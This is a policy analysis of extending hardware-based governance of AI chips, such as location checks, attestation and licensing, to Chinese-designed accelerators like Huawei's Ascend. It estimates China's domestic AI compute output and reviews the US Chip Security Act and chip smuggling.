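# Extending Hardware Governance to AI Chips Made in China and Other Rival States

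## What is hardware governance of AI chips, and why do Chinese chips fall outside it?

Hardware governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place and have one owner at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for hardware governance on this difference and on the small number of companies able to make the chips, most of them in countries allied with the United States. Developers of the most capable models also need thousands of chips working together, so a government that can monitor or limit the chips gains some control over the models.

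AI accelerators, or AI chips, are data-centre processors built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most proposals for governing them start from accelerators designed by Nvidia in California and fabricated by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. China now has its own accelerators, led by Huawei's Ascend line, and no American rule can place a governance function inside them because of who makes which part.

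### What an accelerator consists of, and who makes it

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished package. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the package's two core components are a logic die, which performs the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside it and supplies it with data. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies. Thousands of tiny wires connect the HBM to the logic die across an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper routing. Joining these pieces is called packaging. It has become more important because a single logic die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

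Every accelerator also carries firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages it while it runs. Firmware may be the most important part for governance, since system software can constrain a chip's behaviour for as long as the chip runs, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

| Step | Nvidia accelerator | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
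| Design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei (China) |
| Logic die | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China); TSMC for many earlier dies |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC (China), plus stockpiled and smuggled Korean HBM |
| Packaging | TSMC, with its CoWoS process | China's packaging industry, whose main firms include JCET, Tongfu and Huatian |
| Approval of firmware | Nvidia | Huawei |
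| Programming software | CUDA | CANN |

A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had got around US export controls by buying the TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the most likely supplier of the memory in Huawei's current Ascend 950 series, but this is partly an inference. Huawei calls the two memory types HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 but has not disclosed where or how they are made, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes them as jointly developed with CXMT. Epoch AI thinks the memory in the cheaper variant, the 950PR, is probably closer to ordinary low-power memory than to true HBM.

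A domestic AI chip is an accelerator designed by a firm of the state in question, outside US design jurisdiction. Some of its parts may come from abroad, so a chip like the 910C still counts as domestic. A Western-designed chip is one from Nvidia, AMD, Google or another US or allied designer, wherever it is fabricated. Design is a sensible place to draw the line because the designer decides which functions go into the chip.

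Huawei wants to depend even less on outside companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a plan to own the manufacture of logic, memory and packaging. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* also describes a toolmaking venture, SiCarrier, and an expansion of Huawei's own factories.

### Governance features and the key behind them

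A governance feature is a function in or beside a chip that lets someone other than its owner verify or limit where the chip is or what it does. The usual term in the literature is "hardware-enabled mechanism". O'Gara and colleagues extend the term to network cards and switches, and note that some versions may need only a firmware update and no new silicon.

Four kinds come up again and again:

- In a location check, servers at known sites send the chip a signal and time the reply, which gives a maximum distance between chip and server.
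- Usage reporting gives a regulator or auditor a trustworthy record of quantities such as the amount of computation or the hours of operation.
- Under licensing, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and slows down or shuts off once it has performed the operations that the licence covered.
- In workload verification, the chip signs a certificate that ties a model or an output to the code and data behind it.

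Hardware governance relies on a few security functions. The root of trust is the unchangeable code and secret key in a chip on which all its other security claims depend. Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware signed by an approved key. Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which an outsider can check. Confidential computing uses hardware isolation to hide data and code from the machine's operator, and can attest to what is running.

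Much of this is already in commercial use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the examples of Apple, which keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones this way, and Google, which checks remotely for compromised chips in its data centres. The same paper warns that manufacturers do not typically build these functions to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state that wanted to hide a violation would be such an attacker. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

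Whoever holds the signing key for secure boot controls what the firmware permits. This is normally the vendor, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and give signing authority to a chosen verifier. The US government could in principle order Nvidia to cooperate with such a transfer, but a transfer for Huawei's Ascend chips would need Huawei's consent and, in practice, surely Beijing's.

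A chip from a rival's supply chain might also not match the design that the parties agreed on. Design attestation means checking a manufactured chip's physical layout against that design. The alternative is to attach an external verification device, such as a network tap, a power sensor or a sealed enclosure, which checks the chip's use without relying on the chip's own features.

### Where American leverage comes from, and where it stops

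Nvidia, AMD and Google are subject to US law, so Congress can set requirements for their chips, as the Chip Security Act would. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Software, firmware or even periodic audits of the buyer's premises would satisfy the definition, so the mechanism need not be built into the silicon.

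In early December 2026, the last lawmaker who had to approve the bill agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nvidia had already said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

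The manufacturing chain adds to this hold. CNAS explains that US licensing requirements cover shipments of AI chips above certain performance levels if the chips contain American components or the manufacturer used American tools or software. This includes chips that TSMC makes for its customers. US controls also bar Chinese firms from using overseas fabrication plants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the densest chips, and Nvidia buys its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from three firms, two in South Korea and one in the United States. Because so few companies are involved, Washington and its allies can attach conditions to almost any advanced accelerator sold outside China.

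Washington can also offer rewards. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said it could exempt chips with such hardware from some export controls. This gives American designers that want foreign customers a commercial reason to include it.

None of this works on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei designs them, SMIC fabricates the logic die, the memory comes from CXMT or a stockpile, and the buyer is typically a Chinese company. In practice the sale needs no American approval, so the US has no licence to attach conditions to, and an exemption from licensing would give the seller nothing. The licensing rule might still apply on paper, because SMIC depends on foreign equipment. American Affairs describes pressure on the company to stretch that equipment to its limits for Huawei's most advanced designs. If some of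 the tools are American, the US has a legal claim on the chips made with them, but a licence requirement only constrains sellers who would apply for a licence.

The United States and its allies can still withhold chipmaking equipment and components from China. US controls restrict the sale of advanced lithography machines and HBM to China. The Match Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so there are sales left to restrict.

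Shortages already affect Huawei's chip designs. Epoch AI attributes the Ascend 950's smaller logic dies to the difficulty of getting enough good dies from SMIC, and its split into two memory variants to the scarcity of HBM. Such supply pressure can reduce the number and performance of Ascend chips, but it cannot add a location check to them.

### The Chinese designers

Huawei has the largest share of the Chinese market among domestic designers, but it is not alone. The main names are:

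- Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company, which designs the Ascend line and the CANN software.
- Cambricon, an AI-chip specialist whose flagship in September 2026 was the 590, with a successor on the way.
- Hygon, which makes server processors as well as accelerators and started out with processor technology licensed from AMD.
- T-Head, the chip-design arm of the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba.
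- Kunlunxin, which grew out of the in-house chip unit of the search company Baidu.
- Moore Threads, a maker of graphics processors that also handle AI work.
- Biren, a Shanghai start-up whose first accelerators TSMC fabricated.

Smaller firms such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also sell accelerators. TrendForce relays reports that Cambricon and T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM, so some of these companies may come to share suppliers with Huawei. Even then, an arrangement with Huawei alone would not cover several independent designers, each of which decides what goes into its own chips.

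### Three aims that Chinese chips affect differently

American writing on governance features tends to group several purposes together, though the differences between them matter a good deal for Chinese chips. CNAS, for example, lists detecting smuggling, enforcing domestic reporting rules and verifying future international agreements as benefits of the same family of mechanisms.

Enforcing export controls means tracking where Western-designed chips end up. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A working location check would have exposed the shipment to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes location verification as a key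 proposal for enforcing these controls.

An Ascend chip in a Chinese data centre needs no such tracking because it was not smuggled there. It matters to export controls because the better China can supply itself with substitutes, the less it loses when the United States refuses to sell it Nvidia chips. CFR therefore treats China's production capability as a critical factor in the debate over what to sell.

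If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, they would need a way to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues divide this into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared chips, which a party owns or makes but has not reported, threaten the second task whoever designed them, so verification would have to account for every accelerator.

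The two sides would also need a common measure of computing power. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the on-paper processing power of one Nvidia H100. It leaves out memory and software, and Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

Both governments would have to accept the features used in such an agreement, and some researchers have designed for this from the start. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the accelerator and an open-source secure processor. All of the accelerator's traffic would pass through this processor, which would accept new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it and would send nothing out without the owner's permission.

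O'Gara and colleagues, writing about export controls, suggest that location attestation could help someone deactivate diverted chips in controlled countries. A Chinese official who had read both papers might well suspect that the treaty mechanism was really an export-control mechanism. The Clipper chip of the 1990s is a precedent for this worry. The US National Security Agency promoted it as a security device, but it contained a back door for government officials.

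The final aim is domestic regulation, in which a government sets rules for companies on its own territory. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and O'Gara and colleagues think hardware reporting could support such rules. Chinese chips pose no jurisdictional problem here. China's government can order Huawei to add a function, just as Congress can order Nvidia to, and American data centres are unlikely to contain many of Huawei's Ascend chips. But a feature that China adopted for its own purposes would not by itself reassure US officials, because Huawei would still hold the key that signs the firmware.

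## How much AI compute can China produce with its own chips?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent on paper to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. The figure rises to 6% at the high end of Epoch's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

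| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100e, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100e per chip, 2026 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each does nearly seven times as much arithmetic, so together they provide roughly 25 times as much compute.

Epoch compares two individual firms here, so neither total covers a whole country. Elsewhere in its model, Epoch puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute production at about 80%. If that is right, all Chinese designers together will produce roughly 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

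### How the 1.5 million breaks down

Epoch bases its 2026 figure on memory supply because it thinks Huawei will run out of memory before anything else. For each supply, it works out which Ascend model the memory fits and how many of those chips the supply is enough for.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
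| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column is calculated from Epoch's total and its conversion method. Epoch divides a chip's peak throughput on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which makes an Ascend 950 worth about half an H100. The 910C has no native 8-bit support, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers instead. For the total to be 880,000, each 910C must count as about 0.8 of an H100, more than its successor, the 950. The 910C probably counts for more because its two logic dies are about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's two are about 400 each.

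Huawei's 910Cs and its 950DTs with smuggled memory make up over 40% of its 2026 compute, and they all depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Half of the units are 950PRs, whose memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for "prefill", the stage in which a language model reads its prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved, so slow memory slows it less than it slows "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer and has to read its weights from memory repeatedly.

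Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports the 750,000 figure as a production target, not a count of finished chips, so the figure deserves some caution. Epoch points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because half of Epoch's total is itself a Huawei target.

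A better check is the market research firm IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, reported in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Leaving aside its small exports, Huawei would need to ship over 900,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year. That would be difficult but not implausible, since Huawei planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for that period.

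### The stockpiles of Korean memory and Taiwanese dies

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US export controls on it took effect. SemiAnalysis traced 11.4 million of these to Samsung. The Commerce Department announced the controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between.

Epoch's estimate of what was left at the start of 2026 is easy to follow:

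- At 16 gigabytes a stack, 13 million stacks hold 208 million gigabytes. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or about 166 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. These hold about 97 million gigabytes between them.
- Epoch assumes that only 80% of packages come out working, so Huawei used up about 122 million gigabytes to make those chips.
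- The remaining 45 million gigabytes, at the same packaging yield, is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch thinks Huawei put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips, which left enough HBM in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. This brings the total to 430,000 and uses up the stockpile.

The result is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stacks. If that share were 70% instead of 80%, the leftover stock would be enough for about 150,000 chips, not 280,000. The smuggling estimate is even less certain, and Epoch calls it highly speculative. Epoch took the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM to China, counted everything above their normal level as smuggling, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each.

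Huawei also had a stock of logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei got more than 2.9 million from TSMC, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months. It did not expect this to hurt Huawei much, because SMIC could by then make plenty of Ascend dies. SMIC's 2025 output alone would have been enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends that year, because it lacked the HBM to finish more.

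SemiAnalysis also forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected CXMT to supply about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch's later estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM is almost the same. Epoch's total is higher mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory and is designed for the stage of the work where memory speed matters least. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them at large scale.

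### Why memory is the limit now and chip performance will be later

Epoch also models Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM, to estimate what China can sustain. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will start each month for HBM: 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's in 2026, with the CXMT share falling to 65% in 2028 as rival Chinese designers take more. It also assumes that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

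On these assumptions, Huawei's output grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to around 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output grows to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's stays at around 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei's Chinese rivals could turn their share of the memory into compute as efficiently as Huawei does, China's total for 2028 would be about 1.5 million H100e.

The 2026 figure of 880,000 includes the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggled memory, while the 2028 figure of 1 million excludes all three, so the small difference between them doesn't mean Huawei will hardly grow. If Huawei kept making chips like the 950PR, it would exceed 1 million in 2028.

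Epoch splits the gap between Huawei and Nvidia into two factors:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

Counting only Huawei's domestic HBM, Nvidia's lead in total compute is nearly 200-fold in 2026 (73 × 2.7). In 2028 it is about 100-fold (11 × 9). The first factor, the gap in memory supply, shrinks as CXMT expands and wastes less of what it makes. The second, the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, grows as Nvidia's chips improve, and this offsets much of Huawei's gain.

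Nvidia's advantage per chip comes partly from transistor density. The TSMC process used for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between its 950 and 970 chips, so most of that gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package.

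More silicon is hard to get out of a process with many defects. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies drops exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same yield formula gives about 18% for dies the size of the 910C's and about 35% for dies the size of the 950's. These are calculations, not measurements of SMIC's yields, but they show why Huawei accepted a smaller die for the 950.

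For the years after 2028, Epoch offers only a rough calculation with optimistic inputs. It assumes that China's memory makers will reach 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is a lot of compute, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. The calculation also depends on the memory and performance of the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications.

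### Why a share of chips is so much larger than a share of compute

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, and puts their share of the world market at about 13%. This differs from Epoch's 4% because the two figures measure different things.

DIGITIMES compares all Chinese vendors combined with the whole world. Its figures imply a world total of about 16 million accelerators, of which Nvidia's 5.9 million would be little more than a third. Much of the rest presumably comes from AMD, Google and Amazon, the other big designers that Epoch AI tracks in its work on chip components. Most importantly, counting units gives an Ascend 950PR the same weight as an Nvidia Rubin, which has 17.5 times the peak 4-bit throughput.

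The two estimates are close after a rough conversion. If the 2.123 million Chinese chips all performed like the average Ascend of 2026, they would equal about 1.25 million H100e, or a little over 5% of Nvidia's output and a smaller share of the world's.

Other unit counts are higher. Global Times reports a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026, which probably covers the whole Chinese market, including foreign chips. Tom's Hardware cites an earlier TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers would capture about half of that market, which would mean 2.5 million domestic chips. If those chips matched the average Ascend's performance, they would equal 1.5 million H100e, or about 6% of Nvidia's output.

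Reliable output figures for the other Chinese designers are scarce. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market, far ahead of Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon. IDC's figures imply a larger share for the smaller firms. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, so if IDC's percentage refers to units, the whole market was about 2 million chips. Subtracting Nvidia's and Huawei's chips leaves about 740,000 for all other firms, including AMD. That number is hard to reconcile with DIGITIMES's total for the year.

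Revenue suggests that at least some of these firms are small. MetaX and Moore Threads each reported about 1.5 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $230 million. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips over the year, which averages to $3 billion a quarter, about 13 times as much as either firm reported.

All of these market counts are uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that its share of the Chinese accelerator market had fallen to zero, which is inconsistent with IDC's 34%. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but IDC still had Nvidia ahead in the first half. Xu also admitted that Huawei lacks the capacity to meet demand even in China.

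### The 2027 roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The cheaper 960PR will follow in the third quarter. The Indian Express gives the same schedule. Huawei plans to release the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and says each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the last.

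Epoch expects the gap in peak performance between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, but the 2027 figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives on the earlier date with twice the 950's performance, the 2027 gap would be about 9 times.

Switching to the 960 may not add much to Huawei's total computing power. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the 960 will have 288 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch thinks most of the 950DTs in 2026 have 96 gigabytes. The memory for one 960DT would therefore be enough for three of these 950DTs, which together would do about 50% more arithmetic. While HBM is scarce, the switch could lower the total unless Huawei also sells a version of the new chip with less memory.

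Huawei is already struggling to supply the 950DT. The AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing tight component supply. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a Taiwanese report from around the start of December, says some companies that had turned to Huawei's Ascend chips in the previous two months faced delivery dates in the second half of 2027. It links the rush to a new round of US export controls in November.

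### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

Reports from late 2026 cast doubt on Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's newest HBM, HBM3E, had only reached risk production, an early run before a manufacturer has fully qualified the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 if testing goes well.

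The 240,000 chips would need almost a million working memory stacks. Huawei is already shipping 950DTs, so it has some supply of memory. CXMT or XMC may be making more of an older type than outsiders know. Otherwise, either Epoch's figure is too high or more of the memory comes from abroad than Epoch assumes.

CXMT's yields are also poor. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the company's HBM3E is usable, against around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. The article also reports a claim that the memory performed more like the previous generation in testing. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a weaker, second-hand source, gives a similar yield of 25% to 30% for CXMT's older HBM3. If that figure is right, CXMT has trouble with stacking in general,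 not just with its newest product.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. A worldwide shortage of ordinary memory lifted the gross margin on its main business to nearly 85% in the first half of 2026. Each wafer CXMT moves to HBM could have made ordinary memory at a large profit, and it may have to throw away most of the HBM it produces. Beijing may well insist that CXMT make HBM despite the lost profit.

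SMIC's capacity might limit chip production more than either Epoch or SemiAnalysis assumed. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe chipmakers competing for the production lines that Ascend dies also need. SMIC was using 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, although that figure covers everything it makes, including many simple chips for consumer electronics.

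SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that he thinks the supply of AI-related memory may then roughly match demand while computing chips stay short. This fits Epoch's view that memory will matter less by 2028, but it suggests a shortage of logic dies as well as weak chips. Epoch accepts that its domestic-only figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

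New production lines will take time. SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own. But 24-ore's *SMIC*, citing Reuters, reports that some of SMIC's equipment orders take more than 24 months to arrive. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

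### Reasons to think they are too low

CXMT could also get nearly three times as much HBM from the same wafers if it raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%. Epoch's estimate already assumes some improvement by 2028, so higher yields would raise it only if they came faster than Epoch assumes.

Huawei is developing its own HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design bonds whole wafers together instead of linking the layers with vertical wires through the silicon, and iXBT's article warns that the precision this requires could lower yields and raise costs. These details come from the programme of a 2027 engineering conference, so they give little indication of how many of these chips Huawei can make.

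Smuggling HBM could raise output much faster. Epoch considers a deliberately extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling on that scale is implausible, but Chinese firms openly bought 13 million HBM stacks in 2024, so a few months of lax enforcement or a change in US policy could significantly raise Huawei's output.

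Huawei could also build more chips with ordinary memory. Its published plans show no sign of this, but the 950PR shows that it can, and CXMT already makes such memory in bulk. SMIC would then limit how many chips Huawei could build.

Measuring in H100e may understate Huawei's Ascend chips for some kinds of work, but not for training, where immature software holds them back. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. The leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia hardware.

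DeepSeek reports that the 950DT runs finished models at 30% to 40% of the performance of Nvidia's B200, and slightly faster than the H200. Other users may not do as well, because DeepSeek has tuned its software closely to the chip. Still, this is much better than the chip's peak arithmetic would suggest, probably because decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measured by total bandwidth, Huawei's output on domestic HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%. An agreement that counted only peak arithmetic would therefore underestimate China's capacity to run models.

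After 2030, how much AI compute China can produce depends on LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic dies to fit in more transistors than SMIC can print in one layer. Huawei's first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 for phones, is already in mass production, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. Ascend dies are harder to stack because they are larger and run hotter than phone chips. On Epoch's illustrative yields, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies, even before counting bonding failures. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic on a much denser process.

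## What is gained by governing only Western-designed chips?

Even without an agreement with China, the United States and its allies could put governance features in the chips their own companies design, which would cover most of the world's new AI compute. On Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia alone accounts for about 95% of the combined output of Nvidia and all the Chinese designers. Including AMD, Google and Amazon would raise the Western share further.

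A particular law may cover far fewer chips than the West designs. The Chip Security Act, the most advanced attempt to require hardware governance features, excludes every chip inside the United States.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. A committee voted 42 to 0 in its favour in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures aimed at China, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The Act was still waiting for a vote on that package in early December, but it will probably become law because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

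The negotiators had not published the final wording either. Eastland's unnamed sources describe only minimal changes, so the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, filed in June is probably a fair guide. It would set this timetable, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

- Within 210 days, the Commerce Department tells Congress which security mechanisms it plans to propose.
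- Within 270 days, it publishes draft rules.
- Within one year, it issues the final rule and starts to require a mechanism for exported chips.
- Within two years, and annually for three years after that, it assesses whether stronger mechanisms are worth having. It may then take up to two more years to require them.

Besides location checks and periodic audits, Commerce could accept regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. This would suit an American cloud provider running its own data centre abroad. Commerce could also approve any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips to a destination of concern. Those destinations include every country under a US arms embargo, including China.

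The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which would disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. These clauses limit only what the Act itself orders. They do not ban Commerce from imposing such requirements under its other export-control powers, which the same list of clauses leaves intact.

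### Catching smugglers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer".

The same hearing covered Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after inspections were blocked, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips.

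A location check would help because it doesn't require an on-site inspection. A smuggler can keep the chip offline, but then it stops replying to the server, and officials know which buyer to question, though not where the chip went.

This works only if someone tells the government when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The version that the House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, would require companies to report such failures. Huizenga's June amendment says only that the final rule "may include" that requirement. This seriously weakens the provision, because a chipmaker has little commercial reason to report its own customers.

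Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". If operators know when inspectors are coming, they can move incriminating hardware off the site first. The objection seems right, and it is just as easy to bring chips in for an inspection and remove them afterwards. A smuggler in Malaysia described by CNAS set up his chips in a local data centre only until the inspectors had seen them.

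Detecting a smuggled Nvidia chip in China helps by deterring the next shipment and cutting off the intermediary. It would not bring the chip back or, without a kill switch, stop it from working. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in November 2026. Location checks could speed up such decisions by providing evidence earlier.

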